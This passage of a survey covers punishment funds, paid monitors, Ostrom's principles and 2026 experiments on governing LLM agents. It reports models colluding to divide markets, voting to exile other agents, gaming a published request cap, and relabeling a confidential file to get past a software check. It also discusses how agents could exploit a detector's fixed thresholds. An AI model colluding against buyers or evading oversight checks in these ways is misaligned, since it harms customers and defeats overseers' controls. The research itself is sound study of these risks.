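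Peer punishment was less efficient in practice than in theory. In the groups with the stricter fund, players averaged 4.49 units a round under peer punishment and 4.46 with the fund, including the 3 units they started with. Some players in the peer-punishment game still free-rode, and those who punished them earned 3.78 on average, compared with 4.77 for contributors who left punishment to others. But peer punishment was more stable than Zhang and colleagues had expected, and declined only slowly.

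The students behaved much as the theory assumes. When they switched strategies, about 71% of the time they chose one that was currently earning more. They may have done this more often because they could see everyone's earnings and had little time to think.

Zhang and colleagues excluded retaliation and the punishment of contributors, both of which would have made peer punishment look worse. They also excluded corruption, which would have made the fund look worse. Participants didn't have to create the fund themselves, so the experiment shows that people will join such an institution, but not that they would invent one.

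### Paying the monitors

A punishment fund can act only on violations that someone has detected. Powers and colleagues therefore ask when self-interested agents would take on the work of monitoring. In their model, *n* agents can contribute to a common pool, and *m* of them also act as monitors. The other quantities are:

- *c*, the cost of contributing
- *a*, the amount that each contribution adds to the pool
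- *h*, the number of agents that each monitor checks
- *d*, the cost of each check
- *s*, the sanction for an agent caught free-riding

If no two monitors check the same agent, the chance of being checked is *hm/n*. Contributing is worthwhile if it costs less than the average sanction for free-riding:

`c < (hm/n) × s, which simplifies to m/n > c/(hs)`

This is the same deterrence condition, except that the probability of detection now depends on how many agents choose to monitor. Agents will monitor only if they are paid more than *hd*, the cost of their checks.

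If the group makes its fees voluntary, an agent that pays bears the full cost, while everyone benefits equally from the resulting cooperation. Self-interested agents therefore stop paying, the monitors stop working, and contributions to the common pool stop too. Powers and colleagues show that this happens for all parameter values. The weaker fund in the Vienna experiment failed for the same reason, since it did not punish people who didn't support it.

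The alternative is to take the monitors' pay out of the common pool before dividing the rest. Let *b* be the share set aside. If everyone contributes, the pool holds *an*, so each monitor receives *ban/m*. This covers the cost of the checks if

`ban/m > hd`

Substituting the smallest number of monitors that keeps everyone contributing gives

`b > cd/(as)`

The group's total monitoring cost doesn't depend on how many agents each monitor checks, because a monitor that checks twice as many agents costs twice as much, but the group needs only half as many monitors.

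Suppose 100 agents can each contribute 1 unit, and each contribution adds 3 units to the pool. The sanction is 4 units, and each monitor checks five agents, giving up 0.2 units per check.

```
Monitors needed:   1 / (5 × 4) = 5% of agents, or 5 monitors
Cost of checking:  5 monitors × 5 checks × 0.2 = 5
Common pool:       100 contributions × 3 = 300
Share needed:      5 / 300 = about 1.7%
```

With five monitors, an agent has a 25% chance of being checked, so the average sanction for free-riding is 1, exactly the cost of contributing. Agents then do equally well by contributing or free-riding, so the group should add a sixth monitor. Setting aside 2% of the pool would pay for all six. Each agent would then net 1.94 from the pool, compared with 2 if everyone cooperated without monitoring and 0 if nobody contributed.

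The institution deducts the 2% before dividing the pool, so no agent can avoid its share. In the terms used earlier, the deduction is regimented. The group still has to agree on the percentage, but Powers and colleagues leave that bargaining out of this model.

### The first monitors work for nothing

The same model has a second equilibrium, in which nobody contributes and nobody monitors. If nobody contributes, the pool is empty and cannot pay monitors. Without monitors, free-riders face no sanction, so no agent gains by being the first to contribute.

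To escape, at least 5% of the agents in the example would have to monitor without pay, losing 1 unit each per round. Their checks would make contributing worthwhile for the others, and the pool could then start paying the monitors. A group that sets aside 2% of the pool needs 84 contributors to cover the cost of five monitors, while a group that sets aside 10% needs 17. Powers and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a high percentage and lowering it once cooperation is established. The surplus could also repay the first monitors, but agents that consider only their immediate payoff still would not volunteer. In practice, the operator of a new market could pay for the first checks.

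The condition for cooperation also leaves out the part of its own contribution that an agent gets back. With 100 agents, this is only about 0.03 units, and counting it lowers the required share of monitors from 5% to about 4.85%. The error is much larger in small groups. In the four-agent game from the first section, an agent that contributes 1 unit gets 0.5 back, so a fine above 0.5 is enough if detection is certain, but under the condition as stated the fine would have to be above 1.

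Five monitors are enough only if they coordinate their checks. If each chose five agents at random, two or more monitors would sometimes check the same agent. An agent's chance of being checked would then fall from 25% to about 23%, and the group would need a sixth monitor.

A harder problem is that the model assumes monitors do the work they are paid for. A self-interested monitor could take the payment and report no violations without checking. The group would have to check the monitors too, or pay them in a way that rewards accurate reports.

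### Ostrom's principles for lasting institutions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, including some arrangements that have lasted up to a thousand years. These are common-pool resources, meaning that it is costly to keep people out. Overuse can destroy them, and governments had often assumed that the only remedies were private ownership or central control. Ostrom found that users could also govern a resource themselves, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) identified eight principles behind institutions that lasted:

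1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. The users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions are graduated.
6. Users have a cheap and accessible way to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organize.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, with local groups at the base.

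Monitoring can take little extra effort when the rules give participants a reason to do it. In some irrigation systems, farmers take turns drawing water. The farmer whose turn is ending might want to continue, but the next farmer is waiting and has good reason to make sure the turn ends on time. A designer of software institutions could imitate this by letting each agent use a resource only after the previous agent releases it.

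### The principles as a computer program

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned the first six principles into formal rules. They used the Event Calculus, a logic for working out from a record of events what is true at any given time, including what each agent has the power to do. One rule, in simplified form, reads:

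```
An agent has the power to demand resources if
    it is a member of the institution
    and it has not made a demand in this round
    and it is not under sanction
```

A demand from any other agent has no effect. Other rules let a "head" allocate resources and count votes, a "gatekeeper" admit and exclude members, and a "monitor" report agents that take more than their allocation. The system relies on enforcement for the limit on what agents take, because they can physically exceed it.

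Pitt and colleagues then simulated institutions with 100 members and 20 outsiders sharing a resource that refilled at varying rates. They ran 100 trials for every combination of principles. Each trial lasted 500 steps unless the resource ran out or no members were left. A member could make no demands for five steps after a first offence, ten after a second and 15 after a third. A fourth offence led to exclusion.

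When all the members obeyed the rules, most institutions with only the first two principles collapsed after about 140 steps, but all those with the first three lasted the full 500. When half the members sometimes took up to 20% too much and some others made mistakes, most institutions with the first three principles collapsed before step 140.

The table gives the total amount that the agents took from the resource, as a percentage of the theoretical maximum.

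| Principles in force | All members comply | Half do not comply, and some make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Over 99% | 38% |
| 1–4, frequent monitoring | 20% | 50% |
| 1–5 | Not tested | 77% |
| 1–6 | Not tested | 79% |

Adding the fourth principle, monitoring, kept most of the institutions with disobedient members from collapsing. But these institutions expelled agents for a first offence, including many that had made honest mistakes. The fifth principle, graduated sanctions, gave agents a chance to change their behavior, and no institution collapsed. The sixth let agents appeal, and more members stayed, but a few institutions ran out of resources early because some deliberate offenders also won their appeals.

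Monitoring used up so much of the resource that all the institutions with obedient members, which didn't need monitoring, collapsed before step 150. The monitor checked 10% of members at every step, and each check used 50 units of the resource. With 100 members, this came to 500 units a step, or 5% of the resource's full capacity. When the monitor checked only 1% of members, the same institutions achieved 91% of the maximum. But this lighter monitoring did little good when half the members disobeyed, so the right amount depends on how obedient the members are, which the designer may not know in advance.

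Pitt and colleagues ran one kind of simulation with fixed settings, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions. The monitors never made errors, and voting used no resources. The programmers also decided how agents responded to sanctions, whereas agents in the model by Powers and colleagues choose whichever strategy has the highest payoff.

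The evidence for the third principle is also less clear than it looks. Members voted at every step on whether to ration the resource. In the comparison, an outside authority made the same decision by the same process, but only once every 50 steps. The members may have done better only because they could respond sooner to a shortage.

### Pardons and partial sanctions

An institution may last longer if it does not punish every violation. Powers and colleagues describe two studies from 2017 that tested this in simulations. Lewis and Ekárt found that pardons were important when agents were still learning. Such agents have to try different actions to find out which work, and punishing every experiment can stop them from learning. Kurka and Pitt examined officials that deliberately withhold some of the sanctions they are entitled to impose. When monitoring used a lot of resources, partial sanctioning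 made more effective use of them and coped better with varied behavior.

An institution that pardons some violations must still deter them. In the example with 100 agents, suppose the institution randomly pardons half of the free-riders it catches. The average sanction for those caught falls from 4 to 2, so the group would need ten monitors instead of five to deter free-riding. Pardons based on evidence, such as an agent's clean record, weaken deterrence less than random ones, though agents may learn to keep their records clean until they can profit from a violation.

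### Voting in groups of the wrong size

Agents who vote on their own rules may choose bad ones, even if every agent understands the game. Suppose the 100 agents in the example belong to ten groups of ten, and each group votes on whether to make its own members contribute. The pool is still divided among all 100. If one group adopts the rule, its members contribute 10 units in total and the pool gains 30, but each agent receives only 0.3. Each member loses 0.7 whatever the other groups do, so all ten groups vote against the rule. If all 100 agents voted together on a rule for everyone, they would support it unanimously, because each would net 2 before the cost of monitoring.

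A group would need at least 34 members to gain by adopting the rule on its own. With 34 members, each would net only 0.02, while the 66 agents outside the group would receive 1.02 without contributing.

A vote can also include too many agents. Ostrom found that Spanish irrigation communities needed different rules depending on local conditions, so a majority from wet districts could choose a rule that works badly in a dry one. Under Ostrom's eighth principle, local groups decide local questions and a larger body handles those that affect everyone.

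### Language models that write their own laws

Language models can now propose rules, argue about them and write them as programs. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested this in a version of GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishing lake. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven fish a round, and an agent that catches fewer has to use its savings. If these run out, it starves and leaves the game.

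After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each can propose a law as a short Python program. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move money, or remove an agent from the group. Before the vote, the software tests each law on a copy of the game and shows the agents its immediate effects. If a majority votes for a law, it runs automatically in every later round, so the agents don't need to pay monitors or persuade anyone to obey.

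The experiment used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 40 runs in each condition. The table shows how many runs lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Severely declining | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

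Self-government appeared to help when there was enough fish for everyone. The difference was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.035) but not after correction for the study's six comparisons (*p* = 0.211), so the evidence is only suggestive. Self-government had no significant benefit when fish were scarce.

In the severely declining lake, the final catch could feed four agents but not five. The group could survive by building up savings early and sharing them, or by removing a member. Agents often proposed removal, but across all three lakes only 1.6% of proposals that named an agent to be removed passed, compared with 35.4% of proposals for catch limits. Many proposals also went further than a full group of five needed. In the severely declining lake, 91 of the 118 proposals that named agents would have removed at least two at once, and only one of those 91 passed.

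Rehm then took one law from the simulation and presented it to voters in different forms. When the preview named an agent that the law would remove immediately, 8.3% of votes were in favor. When the law delayed the removal to a later round, so the preview showed no victim, 54.7% were in favor. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not simply missed it. Showing voters the full code lowered support for both versions, but a large gap remained between them.

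Small changes in wording also had a large effect on how agents voted. In the scarcest conditions, 91% of votes supported the voter's own removal when the prompt mentioned a duty to the community, but only 2.5% did when it told agents to act in their own interest. An institution that relies on such votes therefore gives a lot of power to whoever writes the prompts and previews.

On the severely declining lake, giving the community 100 units at the start raised survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, and letting the models reason at greater length raised it by the same amount. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the extra money kept all five members and made up the shortfall by sharing, while all eleven that succeeded with more reasoning removed someone. The study scores these outcomes equally because it counts an exiled agent as removed rather than starved.

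Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised survival to only 15%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The majority vote was therefore not the only obstacle. The single ruler also passed slightly fewer laws than the voters had, so the test does not isolate the effect of concentrating power.

### Electing a leader

Agents can also elect a leader to propose the rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this in another version of GovSim, mostly with groups of eight. Four agents in each group were candidates, and their prompts gave them different degrees of concern for others. Before each round of fishing, the candidates published their policies and the other agents voted. The winner's policy was only advice, since each agent still chose its own catch in private.

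Across the three models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), groups with elections caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. They also caught 16.7% more than the average group with a permanent leader.

That last average combines good and bad leaders. The table shows the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful.

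| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected each round | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, concerned for the group | 221 | 5.8 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

A permanent leader with concern for the group did better than elected leaders and produced a more equal distribution of the catch. But elections usually kept competitive candidates out of power, which is useful in an open system, where a designer rarely knows in advance which agents would lead well.

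How well elections worked depended on who the candidates were and how honest they were. When most candidates were self-interested and the prompts allowed deception, GPT-4o groups with elections survived 1.8 rounds on average, about as long as groups without leaders.

The groups with elections also differed from the leaderless groups in their mix of agents. The leaderless groups had only neutral agents, but half the agents in the groups with elections were candidates, some of whom were instructed to care about others and caught fewer fish themselves. Part of the improvement may have come from these candidates catching less. An experiment could isolate the effect of the vote by keeping the same eight agents and choosing the leader at random.

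Schories (2022), in *The Influence of Indirect Democracy and Leadership Choice on Cooperation*, made a similar comparison with people. Some groups elected the representative who chose a rule, while in others the experimenter appointed one at random. Schories reports a large "democracy premium", and the design controlled for the possibility that more cooperative groups choose different rules. Faulkner and colleagues did not test whether language-model agents are likewise more willing to follow a policy because they voted for the leader who proposed it.

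## A test of enforced rules on language models acting as firms

Cooperation in the fishing simulations helped the agents and harmed nobody else, but cooperation between firms may harm their customers. In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested whether an institution could break up that kind of cooperation between language models.

### Why dividing the market harms buyers

The market comes from an earlier experiment by Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products, A and B. Every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of a product depends on *Q*, the total amount that both firms make of it:

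`price = 100 − Q/2`

Economists call this Cournot competition. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and Firm 2's costs are reversed. The models see past quantities, prices and profits and keep notes from round to round, but they cannot send each other messages.

If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Neither can then earn more by changing only its own output. Both products sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If Firm 1 makes 60 units of A and no B, and Firm 2 makes 60 units of B and no A, buyers get fewer units, both prices rise to 70, and each firm earns 1,800 a round.

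For the firms, this is a social dilemma. Firm 1 could add 20 units of B and earn 2,000, but Firm 2 would earn only 1,200. If both firms did this, each would earn 1,400. Reciprocity can sustain the division, because if one firm enters the other's market, the other can do the same in return. Lin and colleagues report that firms that had abandoned a product did not return to it, and suggest that these firms expected retaliation.

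### From a warning to a suspension

The institution consists of a public rule file, a program that detects suspicious patterns, and a controller that applies penalties. The file lists all the standings a firm can have, the permitted moves between them, and the consequences of each. Pierucci and colleagues call this network of standings a governance graph. A firm starts as active and can become warned, then fined, then suspended, and it can return to active from any of these.

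In each round:

1. Each firm receives a notice of its own standing and its rival's, the kinds of conduct under review, and how to recover.
2. The firms choose their quantities.
3. The detector compares the public record with fixed thresholds. It looks for firms changing output in the same direction at once, quantities that stay close together for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
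4. If the detector finds a suspicious pattern, it opens a case. The controller then changes the firm's standing, but only if the file permits that move, and records the change in a log that nobody can edit.

A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, depending on the firm's record, with a minimum of 200. A suspended firm must produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. A firm earns a credit after two clean rounds, and the credit can lower the fine by one level.

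A firm gets no relief while concentration is above 0.65 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. With two firms, the index is 0.5 if they split a product equally and 1 if one of them makes all of it. A firm can therefore supply up to about 77% of a product without exceeding the limit.

These fines are large compared with the gain from dividing the market, which is 356 a round for each firm. At the lowest rate, a firm loses 630 from a profit of 1,800, so the deterrence condition is met if the institution fines at least 56% of violations. At the highest rate, fining 20% is enough.

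### Results from 270 runs

Pierucci and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a notice that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. It warned that their decisions might be monitored but set no penalty. The third used the enforced rules. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, which made six configurations.

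Each run received a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The tier depends on how concentrated the market for each product is and how unevenly each firm divides its output between the products, both compared with the levels under competition.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean tier, all runs** | **3.10** | **3.02** | **1.82** |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | **50%** | **44.4%** | **5.6%** |
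| Mean tier by configuration: | | | |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

The written prohibition made almost no difference on average, but GPT-5 Mini divided the market more when the prompt prohibited doing so, and Grok-4 Fast divided it less. Each configuration had only 15 runs per condition, so some of this may be chance.

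The enforced rules lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If the rules had no effect, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than this figure suggests, because the six configurations share three models. No run in any condition reached tier 0.

Firms run by different models divided the market about as much as firms run by the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues from a pricing model that differences between agents can undermine collusion, because a less patient firm has more reason to undercut its rival. The two findings are compatible if the three models, all told to maximize long-run profit, were about equally patient.

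### Did buyers gain?

The detector checks for concentration and specialization, which the collusion tier also measures. The notices told firms to "diversify across commodities", so firms could have improved their tier by following this advice without competing any harder.

The difference matters because a firm's mix of products does not determine the price. The table applies the published tier definitions to four possible outcomes in this market. Buyers' surplus is what the units are worth to buyers minus what buyers pay, summed over both products.

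| Each firm's output (cheaper product / other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (46.7 / 26.7) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 | 0 |
| Divided market, low output (60 / 0) | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Divided market, high output (80 / 5) | 57.5 | 1,438 | 3,613 | 4 |
| Even split, low output (30 / 30) | 70 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 0 |

Firms that make 30 units of each product charge the same price as firms that divide the market and restrict output, yet they score 0 on the outcome measure, which counts as a success. The detector might still catch them because their quantities stay close together. Firms that make 80 units of one product and 5 of the other count as severe colluders, although buyers pay less than under competition.

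The high-output case is realistic. Pierucci and colleagues report that firms in the original experiment often settled at around 80 and 5. Lin and colleagues measured buyers' surplus separately and found that many models divided markets but only a few restricted output at buyers' expense. In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely and buyers' surplus fell to about 73% of its competitive level.

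The profits reported for the 2026 experiment don't show whether the ungoverned firms earned more than competing firms would have. Without governance, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run. One of the published notices dates from round 25, so runs lasted at least that long. The ungoverned firms' total is 11% more than competing firms would have earned over 25 rounds (72,222), but less than they would have earned over 28 or more. The published "profit excess" of 26.63 doesn't resolve this, because it appears to compare the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round (79,829 / 2,889 − 1 = 26.63).

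Profits fell to 66,815 under the enforced rules, partly because of the fines. Less efficient production may explain another part of the fall. A firm that diversifies makes more of the product that costs it more, so an even split raises the average cost of a unit from 40 to 45. In the companion paper that sets out the Institutional AI proposal, Pierucci and colleagues describe the experiment as measuring welfare and consumer harm. The published results cover market structure and profits, but not prices or buyers' surplus, so they show that enforcement changed which firm made what but do not show whether buyers were better off.

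### Correction more than deterrence

The institution acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, which suggests that firms did not simply read the rules and comply. The controller refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. In the runs with sanctions, the first took effect around round 5 on average.

This looks more like repeated correction than deterrence, because firms drifted into a pattern, lost money and then adjusted. That can work well in a market that repeats every day, but it offers less protection where a single violation does lasting damage. Some firms were also slow to adjust. By round 25, one firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid 3,028 in fines, faced the 100% rate and had no clean rounds to its credit.

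The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the fines from those of the notices. Firms under the enforced rules received feedback every round on their standing and how to improve it, while firms under the written prohibition got the same text throughout. A fourth condition, with notices but no fines, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the information alone.

The institution also had the advantage of being tested and selected beforehand. Pierucci and colleagues screened several versions, dropped those that failed to reduce severe market division, checked the best ones on a second family of models, and varied the main settings of the version they selected. They then collected fresh runs for the final comparison, so the result is not just due to chance in the selection. But they describe no similar search for the best wording of the prohibition.

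Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that their test, with two firms in a simple market, leaves out contracts, private information, and the entry and exit of competitors. They also warn that firms may learn to exploit fixed thresholds. They recommend tests with three or more firms, with direct communication between firms, and with a wider range of models.

The experiment also had no condition in which participants punished one another. The firms' own retaliation helps keep a market divided, so peer punishment could protect competition only if it came from someone who wanted lower prices, such as the buyers. The experiment therefore compares an institution with a prompt and with no institution, but not with any of the mechanisms that sustain cooperation without a designer.

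### What the design takes from electronic institutions

The rule file serves the same purpose as an ISLANDER specification, and the software that runs the file can make only the moves listed there. Pierucci and colleagues write that AMELI applies sanctions, although its 2004 design had none for an unpaid debt.

Unlike a scene graph, which tracks a conversation, a governance graph tracks an agent's standing, and its arcs are penalties or pardons. The controller lets firms produce what they like within their capacity and penalizes them afterwards, whereas AMELI blocks actions in advance. Only suspension makes an action impossible.

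The detector examines many rounds together, so it can react to patterns that AMELI would miss, such as firms dividing a market through quantities that are each permitted. Its judgments are less certain than AMELI's check of whether a message fits an arc, because a specialized firm may be colluding or just making what it makes most cheaply. Even under competition, each firm in this market supplies 64% of its cheaper product.

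The proposal also uses a grammar for rules that the political scientist Sue Crawford developed with Ostrom. In this grammar, a full rule is a norm plus an "or else" that states what happens to anyone who breaks it. The written prohibition in the experiment had no such clause.

### Is an institution easier to check than its agents?

Pierucci and colleagues make a broader claim, which they call the complexity reduction thesis. Showing that a group of agents is safe by inspecting the agents would require checking each one and each pair, because two agents that behave well alone may collude. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs. A governance graph needs to be checked once, and after that the institution only has to track each agent's standing.

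The comparison leaves out much of the work needed to detect collusion. Collusion is a relationship between agents, so a monitor that looks for firms moving together also has to compare 4,950 pairs among 100 firms, and 161,700 groups of three. A measure of the whole market, such as concentration, avoids this but can miss firms that restrict output while keeping their shares equal. Setting the fines also requires some knowledge of the agents' goals. The experiment did not test the claim because it had only two firms.

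The proposal would also train models on records of behavior under a well-designed institution, instead of or alongside human ratings. This could lead models to behave well even without a monitor. It could also teach them to pass the detector's checks, and a model trained on the collusion tiers above would have no reason to avoid the even split at the price of 70.

*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) extends the governance graph to law and finance, but only as a conceptual framework.

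### A hidden penalty in a pricing market

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) is the closest study to an independent replication, and it measured prices directly. Two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. On Garra's index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.57 with no regulation, 0.24 with a warning in the prompt, and 0.08 with a financial penalty.

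The penalty grew with how much and how long a firm overcharged, and the software deducted it from the firm's profit without explanation. Garra searched the firms' notes and found no clear sign that the models had detected a regulator. Penalties can therefore lower prices without notices or public rules, at least for this model. Each condition had only seven runs, and calculating the penalty required the competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

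The firms' own instructions mattered even more. In those results, the firms had instructions not to undermine profitability. When their prompt instead said that lower prices usually increase sales volume, the index was −0.17 without regulation. But a regulator doesn't normally write the prompts, and a firm's owner may prefer the wording that keeps prices high.

### When a written rule works

In another setting, a written rule did as well as the best software check. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested models that had to delegate work on a confidential file. A specialist inside the organization could do the job, but an outside specialist offered a higher payoff. The file could go outside only with approval or after an authorized removal of sensitive content.

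| Rule | Violations in 384 episodes | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short prompt | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed prompt with the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Software that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
| Software that checks the original restriction | 0 | 95.6% |

The software that checked the current label failed because relabeling or reformatting a file could make it appear unrestricted. All 22 violations happened this way, and DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them. The models had been told in the detailed prompt that such changes do not lift the restriction.

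There were no violations under either the detailed prompt or the stricter software check, but for different reasons. Under the prompt, the models never tried to send the file out improperly. Under the software check, they tried in 51 episodes and the software stopped them every time. In 44 of those episodes, the model then finished the task by a permitted route. Unlike the prompt, the software check doesn't depend on models obeying instructions.

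These results show that enforced rules do not always beat written ones. Differences between the two kinds of task may explain the gap. Sending a file to another organization is a single, recognizable act, whereas "market division" is a matter of degree. The models could also get approval for the outside route and still earn 9 points out of 10, while a firm that avoids market division may give up profit it was prompted to pursue. Abdullah X also cautions that the prompts and the software checks gave models different information, that one model made all the decisions in each episode, and that zero violations in 384 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

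Another experiment by Abdullah X suggests a risk in publishing exact limits. Four agents requested shares of a computing budget, and the software capped every request at 30 units. Agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 more often when they knew the cap. The count rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 requests when agents pursued their own payoff, and from 2 to 16 when they pursued the group's. Also telling agents to request only what the task needed reduced both counts to zero. The notices in the Cournot experiment named the kinds of conduct under review but gave no thresholds, so firms had no exact limit to aim for.

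### Rules that suit some models and not others

A rule that works for one model may fail for another. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) kept the agents and the task the same and changed only the rule for who is eliminated when a group fails. Three agents had to contribute enough to a shared fund. Depending on the rule, a failed round eliminated the poorest agent, the richest, a random one, one chosen by vote, or nobody until the end. Across seven models, changing the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points. Eliminating nobody until the end was the safest rule for six of the models, while eliminating the richest was safest for Gemini 3 Pro.

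The prompt's wording also affected the results, even when the payoffs were the same. In single-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of games with a prompt stating that it would be, and in 22% of games without that statement. The models had used the named victim to avoid contributing. A governance graph tuned on three models would therefore need new tests of both its notices and its fines before anyone used it with other models.

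Some guarantees don't depend on which model is used. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, built a simulated settlement in which software checks every attempted act against the state of the world. When they replaced the original agents with a language model, it reported 2,581 completed tasks, and the software accepted no false report. But when they gave the original agents false information from a trusted source, those agents wasted about 900 actions per run. The software refused every invalid act but didn't make the agents better at their work. Checks of this kind need a fact to compare with the claim, such as whether the water has been drawn. For collusion, a single round's quantities provide no such fact. Marsden and colleagues also did not test agents that were trying to get around the rules.

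## Institutions and evolved cooperation compared in the same games

The Cournot experiment did not test reciprocity or reputation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the first broad comparison of both with designed rules. They had the same language models play the same games under several mechanisms.

### Four mechanisms in four games

The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game for three players, a trust game in which one player invests and the other can share the return, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and gain by naming slightly less than the other. Six models played each other in every combination, and the prompt told each one to maximize its own points. There were four mechanisms:

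- Repetition: the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
- Reputation: players get a new partner every round and can see that partner's recent moves. In a fuller version, they can also see how the partner's earlier partners behaved.
- Mediation: players can delegate their move to a mediator whose plan is public.
- Contracts: players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

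Repetition and reputation correspond to direct and indirect reciprocity. Mediators and contracts are small institutions, because software applies a rule that the players know in advance. But the agents wrote these rules themselves. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted on which one to use.

In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2. Cooperating then earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1. A mediator can achieve a similar result by cooperating for both players if both delegate, and defecting for a player that delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by refusing and defecting.

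The table shows average payoffs across the four games, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common, as in the replicator equation.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's moves only | 0.32 | Not measured |
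| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can sustain cooperation in equilibrium. For example, the 80% chance of another round is well above the 50% that tit-for-tat needs in this prisoner's dilemma. The differences in the middle column therefore come from how the models played. Contracts did best in the mixed population, partly because one good proposal was often enough for everyone, whereas with repetition each model had to work out its own strategy.

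Selection almost eliminated the gap between repetition and the two institutions. This is good evidence that reciprocity can match a designed rule when the same competent agents keep meeting. The evidence is weaker for open systems, because the simulation changed only the shares of the six models and introduced no new strategies, such as one built to exploit the others. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

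The comparison favors the institutions in one respect, because the mediators and contracts were free to run and worked without error. A real contract needs someone to verify what each agent did and collect the payment.

The averages also don't show which models gained. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45.

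### Why reputation worked in one study and not in another

Reputation did worst in CoopEval because the models used the records poorly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, most models also defected at least half the time in the first round, which gave them bad records from the start. Adding information about earlier partners lowered payoffs further, and showing fewer past rounds tended to help.

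Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, got much better results with RepuNet, a system in which agents write a short assessment of their partner after each encounter, with a score from −1 to 1. An agent can share this opinion as gossip, and it decides whether to stay connected to that partner. Twenty agents run by GPT-4o mini played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving program, and made investments that a partner could misuse. Some agents started with instructions to care about the group and others to look after themselves.

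| Share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
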